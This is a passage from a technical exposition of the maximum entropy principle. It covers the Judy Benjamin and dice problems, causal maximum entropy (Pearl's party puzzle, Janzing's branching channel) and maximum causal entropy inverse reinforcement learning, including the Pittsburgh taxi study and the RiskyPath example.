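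That diagnosis of Williams's argument seems right, but it doesn't make .5 correct in every version of the story. Grove and Halpern stress that Judy's proper reaction depends on facts missing from the story, such as what else the officer might have said. For example, suppose he is three times as likely to send this message if Judy is in the Red headquarters area as if she is in the Red second company area. If he is as likely to send it when she is in Blue as when she is in the Red headquarters area, conditioning raises the probability of Blue to .6. If he is only two-thirds as likely to send it when she is in Blue as when she is in the headquarters area, the probability stays at .5. Getting .533 requires a ratio of about .76, which nothing in the story suggests.

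Vasudevan's *Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (2020) defends Judy's .533 on different grounds. Vasudevan suggests that Judy is being charitable to her informant, by assuming that the report leaves out nothing relevant, rather than trying to be as uncertain as possible. That assumption may be reasonable if a careful officer had time to finish the message, but it is harder to justify when the radio has just gone dead. Either way, it is an assumption about the officer, so the answer no longer comes from the constraint alone.

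Others have tried to keep Blue at .5 by changing the measure of distance. Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, argue that Jeffrey's rule, an existing generalisation of conditioning, can solve the problem, and they support their solution with their own distance function. Their approach reverses relative entropy, minimising D(p‖q) instead of the usual D(q‖p), where p is the old distribution and q the new one. McCutcheon (2019), in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, offers an example in favour of this approach.

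The reversed method leaves the probability of Blue at exactly .5, but D(p‖q) is infinite whenever q rules out something that p allowed. It therefore can't handle the news that Judy is definitely not in the Red second company area, which is an ordinary case for conditioning. The usual method handles that news correctly but changes the probability of Blue when the officer has only described Red.

### A rule for starting points only

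Jaynes's position avoids much of this. As Gaifman and Vasudevan read him, he meant the rule only for choosing a starting distribution, and all later updating is by conditioning. Anyone who started with 1/6 for each face should give 1, 3 and 5 a probability of 1/3 each after learning that the roll was odd, and Judy, who already has probabilities, shouldn't use the rule at all. Friedman and Shimony's argument also loses its starting premise, because the equal probabilities were only a step in the calculation and nobody held them as beliefs.

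The position has two costs. The first is that the user needs enough background knowledge to justify the constraint before applying the rule. Jaynes accepted this, and gave a physical reason for caring about a die's average number of spots. The maker hollows out the spots, which removes more ivory from the faces with more of them. Opposite faces add up to seven, so the 4 is lighter than the 3 by one spot, the 5 lighter than the 2 by three, and the 6 lighter than the 1 by five. For a small imbalance, the differences in probability should be in the same proportions:

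(p₄ − p₃) : (p₅ − p₂) : (p₆ − p₁) = 1 : 3 : 5

This is a good reason to think the number of spots is relevant. However, it implies that the probabilities lie on a straight line, whereas the maximum entropy solution is exponential. The two are almost the same for a slight bias, but not at an average of 4.5. Jaynes used further assumptions about how people make dice to argue that the line should curve upwards, so his argument depends heavily on knowledge of dice.

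The second drawback is that some evidence leads the user to discard the distribution and start again. Gaifman and Vasudevan describe a coin marked 0 and 1, where someone assigns a probability of 2/3 to landing on 1. If that person treats the tosses as independent, conditioning on 100 tosses leaves the probability of a 1 on the next toss at 2/3, even if every toss came up 0. Jaynes would conclude that the problem had a constraint nobody had noticed, and would choose a new distribution. Scientists do sometimes reason this way. But the method doesn't specify how large a discrepancy has to be before the user gives up the old distribution, and a person who starts again is no longer updating by conditioning.

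### Ignorance about outcomes and ignorance about chances

Someone who spreads probability evenly over the coin's possible biases, rather than over the possible sequences of tosses, can learn from the 100 tosses without starting again.

Suppose a coin has landed heads three times in a row. If all sequences of tosses are equally likely, past tosses give no information about future ones, and the next toss still has a 1/2 chance of heads. Laplace's rule of succession gives 4/5. The rule treats every bias of the coin as equally likely, which makes every total number of heads equally likely, so in four tosses each total from 0 to 4 has a probability of 1/5. Only one sequence has four heads, so it gets the full 1/5. Four sequences have three heads, so each gets 1/20. After three heads, another head is therefore four times as likely as a tail.

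Both people can claim to be ignorant. The first is ignorant about the outcomes but behaves as if certain that the coin is fair. The second is ignorant about the coin's chance of heads and can learn it from experience. Maximising entropy over whole sequences, with no other constraint, leads to the first person's position.

Neapolitan and Jiang (2014), in *A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy*, apply the second kind of ignorance to a die. You buy a three-sided die at a novelty shop, and a friend who has tossed it many times tells you only that the average was 2. Equal probabilities give that average, so the maximum entropy answer is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). But any die with equal chances of a one and a three also averages 2, so the chance of a two could be anything from 0 to 1. If all these dice are equally plausible, the expected chances are (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), and a two is the best bet.

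Miller and Soleimani (2015) reply in *On an Objective Basis for the Maximum Entropy Principle* by counting sequences. In 1,000 tosses, more than 10²⁴ times as many sequences have frequencies near (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) as near (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). They say the only real assumption in their analysis is that all sequences are equally likely, and they criticise Neapolitan and Jiang for adding an unjustified one by giving equal weight to every die. They also point out that if the friend had also reported an average square of 4.5, the maximum entropy answer would be (1/4, 1/2, 1/4).

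The count is correct, but the assumption behind it is at least as strong as the one it is meant to replace. Giving all sequences equal weight already treats the die as fair, which is hard to justify for a die from a novelty shop. Miller and Soleimani also argue that Neapolitan and Jiang's equal weights conflict with the law of large numbers, because long-run frequencies must settle at fixed values. But those values are the chances of this particular die, and someone who doesn't know the chances can be just as unsure where the frequencies will settle.

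The answers of 1/3 and 1/2 for a two are the ends of a range. Suppose your beliefs about the die are as firm as if you had started with every possible set of chances equally plausible and then seen each face come up a − 1 times. This is a standard Bayesian model for a die, known as a Dirichlet distribution. Once you learn that the long-run average is 2, the probability of a two on the next toss is

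a / (3a − 1)

| Strength of the prior belief that the die is nearly fair, a | 1 | 2 | 5 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(two), given a long-run average of 2 | .500 | .400 | .357 | .336 |

With a = 1, every set of chances is equally plausible and the answer is Neapolitan and Jiang's. As a grows, the answer approaches the maximum entropy value of 1/3. Neapolitan and Jiang use a = 50 to represent a die from a shop with a good reputation. They accept maximum entropy as reasonable if one was already almost sure the die was fair, but prefer 1/2 for the novelty die. The friend's report is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the buyer believed about the shop.

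## Respecting cause and effect

Three people, A, B and C, are invited to a party. A and B decide independently of each other, and of C, whether to go. C doesn't want to see them together, so C plans to ask the host whether both are coming and stay home if they are. How likely is A to go?

Before hearing about C's plan, we might give all eight combinations of guests the same probability, so A goes with probability 1/2. The plan rules out the combination in which all three go. If that is the only constraint, maximising entropy gives the other seven combinations equal probability. A goes in three of them, so A's probability of going falls to 3/7. A and B also become dependent, because A goes with probability 1/2 if B stays away but only 1/3 if B goes.

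This is hard to accept, because C's plan has no effect on what A and B do. Norman Dalkey discovered the puzzle, but Janzing retells it as Pearl's puzzle, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who was the first to use it as a counterexample to maximum entropy.

If we fix the probabilities of the four combinations of A and B at 1/4 each and then maximise entropy, we get the sensible answer that C stays at home when both go and otherwise goes with probability 1/2. A defender can therefore reply that we left out a constraint. But the 1/4s didn't come from data. They were the equal weights we chose before we heard about C, and maximising entropy doesn't justify keeping them fixed while everything else changes. The reason to keep them fixed is that A and B are causes and C's decision is their effect.

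### A ball in a branching channel

Janzing shows the same problem with a simple device. It has three openings at the top and three at the bottom. A ball that enters at top opening 1 reaches a fork and leaves at bottom opening 2 or 3. A ball that enters at top opening 2 or 3 always leaves at bottom opening 1. So there are four possible paths, and the device looks the same upside down.

| Path, top to bottom | Equal weight on paths | Ball enters at the top | Ball enters at the bottom |
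|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 1 to 3 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 2 to 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 to 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Total for top opening 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If we know the ball enters at the top, we have no reason to favour any of the three openings there, so each gets probability 1/3. If the ball reaches the fork, it takes either branch with equal probability. Weighting the four paths equally instead gives the opening that leads to the fork probability 1/2, as if the ball preferred an opening that leaves it more options later. Janzing compares this to intentional behaviour.

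Giving each path equal weight is still reasonable if we don't know which way the ball travels. It is also reasonable if the ball drops from above into a random channel, because then neither opening causes the other.

### Maximising in causal order

The entropy of a cause X and an effect Y together is a sum of two parts:

H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X)

The second part, the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about the effect once we know the cause. The ordinary rule maximises the sum, so it can reduce uncertainty about the cause if this increases the remaining uncertainty about the effect by more. For the ball, equal weight on paths gives 1.040 + 0.347 = 1.386, while equal weight on entrances gives 1.099 + 0.231 = 1.330.

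Causal maximum entropy doesn't allow this exchange. Sun, Janzing and Schölkopf (2006), in *Causal Inference by Choosing Graphs with Most Plausible Markov Kernels*, proposed maximising conditional entropies given the direct causes, and Janzing later defined the rule for a cause and its effect in two steps:

1. Maximise H(X) subject to whatever the constraints imply about the cause.
2. Keep that distribution of X fixed, and maximise H(Y|X) subject to all the constraints.

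The difference can be large when the cause is a continuous quantity and the effect is a yes or no. Suppose the temperature at a beach averages 20°C with a standard deviation of 5°C, and a kiosk opens on half of all days. The average is 23.75°C on days when it opens and 16.25°C on days when it doesn't. Under the ordinary rule, the temperature distribution is a mixture of two bell curves, one for each kind of day, with peaks near 17°C and 23°C and a shallow dip between them. The distribution has two peaks only because the kiosk has two states, even though the kiosk doesn't affect the weather.

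Causal maximum entropy gives the temperature a single bell curve centred on 20°C. The chance that the kiosk opens then rises smoothly with temperature, from about 12% at 18°C to 88% at 22°C. The two-peaked answer would be quite plausible if the causation ran the other way, for instance if the variables were indoor temperature and whether the heating was on.

We can still learn something about the cause from the effect. If the averages for open and closed days were more than about 8°C apart, no bell curve with a standard deviation of 5°C could produce that gap, however sharply the kiosk responded to the weather. The first step would then rule out the bell curve too.

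### Independent mechanisms

Sun and colleagues supported their rule mainly with examples that seem plausible. Sun and Janzing later conceded in *Exploring the causal order of binary variables via exponential hierarchies* that the assumption behind the rule was "certainly hard to justify" theoretically. Janzing's 2021 paper tries to justify it from the principle of independent mechanisms. According to this principle, one process generates the cause, a separate process generates the effect from the cause, and neither contains information about the other.

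For the ball, we can describe the second process by a wiring, which lists the exit a ball would take from each entrance. With three entrances and three exits, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 wirings, and so 81 combinations of an entrance and a wiring. Janzing starts with equal weight on all of them. We then learn that balls follow only the four permitted paths.

Janzing splits this constraint in two. The part about the cause allows the ball to use any of the three entrances. The part about the mechanism requires entrance 1 to lead to exit 2 or 3, and entrances 2 and 3 to lead to exit 1. Only two wirings satisfy this. That leaves six combinations of entrance and wiring, two for each entrance, so entrance 1 has a probability of 1/3.

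But suppose we know only that one particular ball followed one of the four paths. With the wiring unknown, a ball from another entrance might have gone anywhere, so we have to keep every combination in which this ball's path is permitted. That leaves 18 combinations with entrance 1 and 9 with each of the others. The probability of entrance 1 is now 18/36, or 1/2, as the ordinary rule gives.

Both answers are correct updates of the same starting weights, but on different information. The causal answer applies if the constraint describes how the device works, and the ordinary one applies if the constraint is only what someone learned about a single outcome. Likewise, if we know nothing about C's plans and learn the next day only that the three guests weren't all at the party, 3/7 is a reasonable probability that A went. Even then, as with the officer's message to Judy Benjamin, the right answer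 depends on how the report came about.

Janzing extends this reasoning from single balls to long sequences, as in Wallis's counting argument, to arrive at maximum entropy. If we weight all permitted sequences of paths equally, we get ordinary maximum entropy, and in nearly all of these sequences about half the balls use entrance 1. If we instead weight all sequences of entrances equally, and then weight equally the sequences of exits possible for each, about a third of the balls use entrance 1. With constraints on averages, the second procedure leads to causal maximum entropy.

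### When the constraint doesn't split

Janzing justifies assuming that a constraint comes from a mechanism by arguing that simple, restrictive patterns rarely arise by chance. If all the particles of a gas are in one corner of a room, a wall is probably keeping them there. If entrances and exits were independent and all 81 combinations equally likely, a single ball would have a 4/9 chance of following a permitted path, so seeing it do so is hardly evidence of a mechanism. The chance that 1,000 balls would all keep to those paths is about 1 in 10³⁵².

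This is good evidence that some mechanism is at work, but it doesn't show that the constraint splits into one part about the cause and another about the mechanism. Someone could watch each ball enter and then rewire the device so that that particular ball takes a permitted path. All the balls would obey the constraint, even though many of the wirings would have sent a different ball down a forbidden path. Similarly, if a doctor chooses each treatment after examining the patient and all the patients recover, it doesn't follow that each treatment would have cured every patient.

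Janzing excludes such cases by assuming that the mechanisms are independent, and describes the split as an inductive bias that can be justified under appropriate conditions. The split seems a sound default when the constraint comes from studying the mechanism, as with the shape of the channels or C's stated plan. It is less sound when the constraint is an average over cause and effect together, like the temperature on days when the kiosk opens, because such an average doesn't show whether it is information about the cause or the effect.

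*Distinguishing Cause and Effect via Second Order Exponential Models* (Janzing, Sun and Schölkopf, 2009) makes a more direct argument against the ordinary rule. It argues that one should sometimes reject a causal hypothesis because the distribution of the cause and the distribution of the effect given the cause share information. The ordinary rule creates this problem in the beach example. Someone who saw only the two-peaked temperature curve could work out the average temperature on the days when the kiosk opens. Janzing acknowledges that the 2009 paper shows a fault in the ordinary rule but doesn't show that causal maximum entropy is the right replacement.

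### Hunter's counterfactuals

Daniel Hunter, who favoured maximum entropy, had proposed a solution to Pearl's puzzle much earlier. Hunter (1985), in *Uncertain Reasoning Using Maximum Entropy Inference*, argued that combining maximum entropy with probability theory gives a much better grounded theory of uncertain reasoning than its rivals. Hunter (1989), in *Causality and maximum entropy updating*, attributed the puzzle to how we write the constraint. "C stays at home if both go" should be written as a counterfactual, a statement about what C would do if A and B both went, whether or not they do. Updating on this counterfactual by minimising relative entropy leaves A and B independent.

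Hunter's solution resembles Janzing's wirings, since both assign probabilities to what would happen under each possible cause. But Janzing points out that Hunter assumes we already know that the constraint concerns only the mechanism. Janzing's split is meant for cases in which we know only which pairs of cause and effect can occur.

Lukasiewicz (2013), in *Credal Networks under Maximum Entropy*, reports Hunter's further remark that in certain cases, holding the probabilities of the causes fixed while updating gives the same result. Lukasiewicz extends this to whole networks of causes and effects with a rule that takes the variables in causal order and keeps all earlier results fixed.

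One of Lukasiewicz's examples shows that the problem doesn't require two causes. A burglary may set off an alarm, and the alarm may lead Mr Holmes's daughter to phone him. Holmes knows only the probability u that she calls when she hears the alarm. Under the ordinary rule, the probability that a burglary sets off the alarm is

1 / (1 + 2uᵘ(1 − u)¹⁻ᵘ)

This probability is 1/2 if the daughter is as likely to call as not, .41 if she calls nine times out of ten, and 1/3 if she always calls. The alarm seems less reliable as her calls become more certain, because an alarm that is certain to produce a call leaves fewer possibilities open. If entropy is maximized in causal order, the answer is 1/2 however often she calls.

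### Larger causal graphs

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Lukasiewicz proves that any order consistent with the arrows gives the same result if each constraint concerns one variable given its direct causes. C's plan is a constraint of this kind, but many constraints on averages are not. Janzing warns that the order may be ambiguous in those cases.

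Suppose we know that A and B decide independently, and that there is a 40% chance that both will go. If we start with A, the first step gives A a probability of 1/2, and B must then have a probability of 4/5. If we start with B, the numbers are reversed. Neither decision causes the other, so the causal order does not determine where to start.

The procedure can also fail completely. In Janzing's example, two variables X₁ and X₂ can each be 1 or −1, there is no arrow between them, and the constraint is E[X₁X₂] = 1, which means they are always equal. The first step makes X₁ equally likely to be 1 or −1, and then no independent X₂ can always match it. The only solutions consistent with the graph are that both are always 1 or both are always −1, and the constraint gives no reason to prefer either. Janzing concludes that we may not be able to use such a constraint without claiming more than we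 know.

Even when the order is clear, the causal answer can have much lower entropy than the ordinary one. Janzing considers a chain of yes-or-no variables in which a no is always followed by another no. A competition with ten knockout rounds has this structure, since anyone who fails a round is out. Each contestant has eleven possible outcomes, from failing the first round to passing all ten.

| | Ordinary maximum entropy | Causal maximum entropy |
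|---|---|---|
| Probability of passing the first round | 10/11 | 1/2 |
| Probability of passing all ten rounds | 1/11 | 1/1,024 |
| Entropy | 2.398 | 1.385 |

The ordinary answer for the first round is absurd because it implies that adding later rounds would make the first one easier to pass. Janzing counts the lower entropy of the causal answer as a gain, since knowing the causal order has left us less uncertain. But the causal order doesn't rule out any distribution over the eleven outcomes, because suitable pass rates for the rounds can produce every such distribution. The extra certainty comes from assuming an even chance of passing each new round.

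Under log loss, a forecaster who uses the ordinary distribution loses 2.398 whatever happens. One who uses the causal distribution loses 6.93 if the contestant passes every round, so the causal rule lacks the worst-case guarantee that supported the ordinary one. The causal rule still depends on the list of outcomes, and Lukasiewicz notes that its answer changes with the variables, their possible values and the graph.

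### Using the rule on data

Sun and colleagues designed their rule to identify which variable is the cause. The method computes the causal maximum entropy distribution for each possible order of the variables and chooses the order that fits the data best. They report that it gave the correct answer for temperature data whose causal direction was known. Sun and Janzing then tried it on 112,164 records from a 1995 US population survey, covering sex, immigrant status, education and income. It identified income as the effect of the others, as they had expected. It also identified the output of simulated logic gates that combine several inputs, although Sun and Janzing don't expect it to work for every kind of gate. These results are encouraging but few, and the survey result was checked only against what the researchers expected.

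More recent work mostly assumes the causal order and uses the rule to combine separate studies. Garrido Mejia, Kirschbaum and Janzing (2021), in *Obtaining Causal Information by Merging Datasets with MAXENT*, ask whether region directly affects people's risk of depression, or whether the two are related only because regions differ in age and sex. Even if no single study records all four variables, the studies together may establish how depression varies with region, how it varies with age and sex, and how age and sex vary across regions. One can then maximise entropy in causal order and compare the multipliers for the different regions. If they are all equal, there is no direct link between region and depression.

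This use of the rule doesn't need the maximum entropy distribution to be correct, which is a considerable advantage. It does need the right causal order, no hidden common causes, and the assumption that a real link never produces equal multipliers by coincidence. The paper says that justifying this last assumption more fully would be a research project in its own right.

The assumed direction can also change a prediction. *Causal vs. Anticausal merging of predictors* (Garrido Mejia, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2024) compares predicting a disease from two risk factors, which cause it, with predicting it from two symptoms, which it causes. Causal maximum entropy leads to logistic regression for risk factors and to linear discriminant analysis, another standard classification method, for symptoms. If all the means, variances and correlations are known, however, the two methods agree on the relative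 importance of the two measurements.

If we don't know how the measurements correlate with each other, the predictions can differ depending on whether we assume they are risk factors or symptoms. Suppose half the people have the disease, and its correlations with the two measurements are .6 and .3. The rule treats risk factors as independent, so the first measurement counts twice as much as the second. It treats symptoms as independent only among people with the same disease status, so the first counts 2.8 times as much. The paper also shows that the rule doesn't always respect the assumed graph. When we know the correlation between two symptoms, the solution can keep them correlated among people with the same disease status, even though the graph makes them independent.

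Garrido Mejia, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data*, extend the method to experimental data. For example, someone might know the effect of each of several drugs from separate trials and want to predict the effect of taking two together. In simulations with five possible causes, the method identified the real ones better with data from experiments on single causes than with purely observational data. With the experimental data, its results were also close to those of a standard independence test that had access to all the variables at once, although the gap was larger when the possible causes affected each other.

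Experimental data predicted the joint effect of two interventions about as well as observational data did, with typical errors of around 5%. All the simulated systems satisfied the assumption that no hidden factor affects both a cause and the outcome. The method can't identify every joint effect.

None of these simulations tests whether maximising in causal order beats maximising everything at once. *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out* (2024) comes closer. It uses a proposed causal graph to predict the relationship between two variables never observed together, then compares the error with that of ordinary maximum entropy, its baseline for prediction without causal knowledge. Someone unsure of the causal order could use the same comparison to check whether a proposed graph predicts better than no graph.

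## Inferring rewards with maximum causal entropy

A record of a taxi driver's turns doesn't directly show what the driver values. Inferring a reward from behaviour is harder than copying the behaviour, but a reward can also help predict what people will do when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax had hardly varied, so past data couldn't show how Danes would respond to a lower one. Economists instead inferred what car owners wanted from their behaviour under the existing tax, then simulated the effects of other taxes.

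### Why behaviour doesn't determine the reward

Suppose a driver always takes the fastest route. A reward of −1 per minute explains this, but so does a reward of −2. So does a reward of zero for everything, because the fastest route is then as good as any other. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) therefore calls recovering an agent's exact reward an ill-posed problem.

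Some of the ambiguity is harmless. If we add 5 to the reward for entering the city centre and subtract 5 for leaving it, every trip that starts and ends outside the centre has the same total reward as before. Gleave and Toyer note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that such changes never alter which policy is best. Other changes do alter the best policy, but perhaps only in situations the observer never saw. For example, a driver who has never met a closed bridge gives little evidence about how they would choose between detours.

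Inconsistent drivers pose the opposite problem. A driver who takes different routes between the same two places is behaving optimally only if those routes tie for best, and often the only reward function that makes them tie is zero everywhere.

### Matching feature totals

In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng suggested a way to do as well as an expert without knowing the expert's reward. Suppose three routes have zero, one and two tolls, and the driver pays half a toll per trip on average. If each toll adds θ to the reward and nothing else affects it, the driver's expected reward is 0.5θ. Any other policy that averages half a toll has the same expected reward, whatever θ is. The same reasoning applies to any number of features, as long as the reward is a weighted sum of them. If f(τ) is the list of feature totals along a trajectory τ, the reward is θ·f(τ) = θ₁f₁(τ) + θ₂f₂(τ) + ⋯.

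Matching the average doesn't settle which policy the driver follows. The driver could toss a coin between the free route and the one-toll route, or take the two-toll route every fourth trip and the free one otherwise. Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008 to choose the distribution over routes with the highest entropy. This is the three-sided die again, with tolls in place of spots, and the solution gives the three routes probabilities of .616, .268 and .116. In general,

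P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z

so routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and a better route is exponentially more likely than a worse one. Here each toll multiplies a route's probability by .434, so the multiplier is log .434, or −0.83. Ziebart and colleagues interpret it as the driver's reward for paying a toll.

This rules out a reward of zero, under which the three routes would be equally likely and the average would be one toll. It also fixes the scale of the reward, since doubling θ would lower the average below half a toll. But fixing the scale this way assumes that the less consistently the driver chooses, the less they care about tolls. And if every route crosses the same bridge, the weight on crossing it cancels out and could still take any value.

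### The Pittsburgh taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They divided the road network into over 300,000 segments and described each route by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their starting points and destinations.

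| Method | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action by action | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum margin method looks for a reward that makes the observed routes clearly better than any others. The action-by-action method gives each turn a probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the reward of the best route that begins with that turn. Maximum entropy beat the action-by-action method by only about one percentage point of distance, though the difference was statistically significant. Maximum entropy also made the drivers' actual routes nearly three times as probable on average. These results show that it predicts routes well, but not that its weights match what the drivers cared about, which nobody measured separately.

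The last two methods differ most clearly when three routes have the same reward and two of them share their first road. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of 1/3. The action-by-action method gives the separate route 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. Ziebart and colleagues consider the action-by-action result a fault because the best route may not be the most probable one. Under their own method, a later fork makes the first road more likely to be chosen. Equal weights on paths had the same effect on Janzing's ball, where it seemed absurd, but a driver might prefer to keep options open.

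### Separating choices from luck

The Pittsburgh study treated the roads as deterministic, so a driver who turned into a street was sure to end up there. If a closed road might force a detour, a trajectory records both the driver's choices and their luck. Given the starting state, its entropy is the sum of two parts:

H(trajectory) = Σ H(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) + Σ H(aₜ|sₜ)

The first part is the transition entropy, the uncertainty about what happens after each action. The second is the causal entropy, the uncertainty about each action given the state in which the agent chose it.

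The driver doesn't control the outcome of an action, but can choose actions with more or less predictable outcomes. Maximising the whole sum therefore favours actions with unpredictable outcomes. Suppose one road leads to a single place and another leads to either of two places with equal probability. With no other constraint, the sum is highest when the driver takes the second road two-thirds of the time, which makes all three outcomes equally likely. Nothing in the problem suggests that the driver prefers unpredictable outcomes. Maximising only the causal entropy gives each road a probability of 1/2.

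Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey proposed this second approach in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). They define causal entropy for the general case in which each action may depend on all the states and actions up to that point, but not on later ones. The more familiar conditional entropy of actions given states also conditions on later states. In the example with two roads, the driver's destination reveals which road they took, so the conditional entropy is 0. The causal entropy is log 2, or 0.693, because nobody knew the destination when the driver chose.

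Maximum causal entropy maximises the total entropy across all the actions, so a policy can be more predictable now in order to be less predictable later. The similarly named causal maximum entropy of the previous section is a different method, which maximises the entropy of each variable in turn.

Ziebart and colleagues also extended Grünwald and Dawid's worst-case guarantee to this setting. A forecaster who knows the transition probabilities predicts each action from what has happened so far. Among all such forecasts, the one with maximum causal entropy has the smallest worst-case log loss over the behaviours that match the feature totals.

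### Deriving the policy and the reward weights

Let f(s, a) be the features of taking action a in state s, and let f̄ be the average feature totals in the record. For trips with a fixed number of steps, the problem is to find the policy π that maximises the causal entropy

E[−Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

subject to

E[Σ f(sₜ, aₜ)] = f̄

The transition probabilities P(s′|s, a) are given. As with the die, we add the constraint to the entropy with a multiplier for each feature:

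L = E[Σ (θ·f(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ))] − θ·f̄

The last term doesn't depend on the policy. The rest is what an agent would maximise if each step gave it a reward r(s, a) = θ·f(s, a) and a bonus of −log π(a|s) for acting unpredictably. This is why we interpret the multipliers as reward weights.

We can find the best policy by working backwards. At the last step only the immediate reward matters, so the policy has to maximise

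Σ π(a|s) (r(s, a) − log π(a|s))

Setting the derivatives to zero gives the exponential form again, with π(a|s) proportional to exp(r(s, a)). For this policy, r(s, a) − log π(a|s) is the same for every action and equals log Σ exp(r(s, a)). This is V(s), the value of being in state s.

At earlier steps, an action also affects where the agent goes next, so we add the expected value of the next state:

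Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first line sums over next states and the second sums over actions. These are the soft Bellman equations. In ordinary planning, V(s) is the largest Q(s, a), and the agent always takes the action with that value. Here V(s) is a soft maximum, a little above the largest Q value. If two actions have Q values of 3 and 1, V is 3.13, and the agent takes the better action 88% of the time. If later rewards count for less, V(s′) is multiplied by a discount factor γ.

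The three equally good routes from the earlier example each have a total reward of 0. The later fork has two choices, so V there is log 2, or 0.693. The shared first road therefore has a Q of 0.693, compared with 0 for the separate road, and the driver takes it with probability 2/3. At the fork, the driver chooses each branch with equal probability, so each of the three routes has a probability of 1/3. With deterministic transitions, the soft Bellman equations always reproduce the 2008 distribution over trajectories, so the Pittsburgh results apply to both versions.

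It remains to find the weights. For a trip that starts in state s₀, the highest value of L for a given θ is

g(θ) = V(s₀) − θ·f̄

The correct weights minimise g. Its gradient is the expected feature totals under the current policy minus the observed totals f̄, so it is zero when they match. This gives a simple procedure:

1. Start with any weights and solve the soft Bellman equations.
2. Calculate the expected feature totals under the resulting policy.
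3. If a feature's total is too high, lower its weight, and if it is too low, raise it.
4. Repeat until the totals match.

For the driver who averages half a toll, we start at θ = 0, where the expected total is one toll. Lowering θ by the difference gives −0.50, and repeating this step gives −0.68, −0.76 and eventually −0.83, the value we found earlier.

Economists had arrived at the same formulas from a different assumption. In their dynamic discrete choice models, as Rawat and Rust explain, people always choose what is best for them, but their choices depend partly on things the observer can't see. If these hidden influences follow an extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities have the same exponential form. Under this account, the extra 0.693 at the fork is the advantage of being able to pick whichever road turns out better on the day. Users of the entropy method don't have to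 accept this account, but it shows that the formula can encode a specific theory of behaviour.

### A risky shortcut

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues had handled random transitions by multiplying each trajectory's weight by the probabilities of its transitions:

P(τ) ∝ exp(θ·f(τ)) × Π P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)

They presented this as an approximation that assumes randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. RiskyPath, an example that Gleave and Toyer adapted from Ziebart's thesis, shows what can happen when the effect is large. An agent can take a long route that is sure to reach a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that is equally likely to reach the goal or to end in a disaster worth −100. We can ignore discounting.

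Weighting trajectories gives the sure route a weight of exp(1), or 2.718. The successful shortcut gets half of that, 1.359, and the disaster gets ½ exp(−100), which is negligible. The probability of taking the shortcut is therefore

1.359 / (2.718 + 1.359) = 1/3

In the causal version, the shortcut has a Q of ½(1) + ½(−100) = −49.5 and the sure route has a Q of 1, so the probability of taking the shortcut is about exp(−50.5), or 10⁻²².

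No agent could behave as the first answer describes. It gives disaster a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁵, but an agent who takes the shortcut a third of the time will meet disaster a sixth of the time. Ziebart and colleagues explain in the 2010 paper that the trajectory formula lets the agent choose how chance events turn out, subject to a penalty. The penalty for a successful shortcut is log 2, so its value is 1 − 0.693 = 0.307, and the possible disaster barely affects how the formula values the shortcut.

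This mistake differs from the attraction to unpredictable outcomes that comes from maximising the entropy of whole trajectories. The table gives the probability of taking the shortcut under each method, when the sure route is worth 1:

| What is maximised or weighted | Shortcut leads to one of two places, both worth 1 | Shortcut gives 1 or −100 | Shortcut gives 10 or −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward plus entropy of the whole trajectory | .67 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
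| Trajectories weighted as in 2008 | .50 | .33 | .9998 |
| Reward plus causal entropy | .50 | 10⁻²² | 10⁻²⁰ |

Including transition entropy adds at most log 2 to the value of the shortcut, which matters only when the other differences in value are small. Weighting trajectories has no effect when the two outcomes are equally good, but it can make a terrible gamble look attractive if the prize is large enough.

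The choice of method also affects what an observer infers. Suppose someone refuses the shortcut 99 times out of 100. The causal version fits this behavior if disaster is worth about −8.2. The trajectory version can't fit it with any penalty, because the successful shortcut alone keeps the predicted probability of taking the shortcut at 1/3 or above. An observer using the trajectory version would have to conclude that the person values the goal less when they reach it by the shortcut.

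Researchers still use the older version. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it, arguing that modelling a full distribution over trajectories handles randomness in the environment, and calls the maximum-entropy distribution "the most correct". RiskyPath is a counterexample to the first claim. Maximising entropy cannot establish the second, since the wrong trajectory model also gives a full distribution that fits its constraints.

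Simulations in the 2010 paper also favour the causal version. In one, three agents chased or avoided each other on a four-by-four grid, where an attempt to move could fail. Across six versions of this game, the causal method consistently predicted the agents' actions better than a method that, like the 2008 one, treats chance outcomes as if the agents could choose them. In another simulation, a mechanic decided which parts of a broken car to test or replace. The causal method predicted these decisions better than a method based on past frequencies, even with a tenth of the data. This comparison is less informative because the frequency method ignored the mechanic's goals.

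### Maximum likelihood and the amount of data

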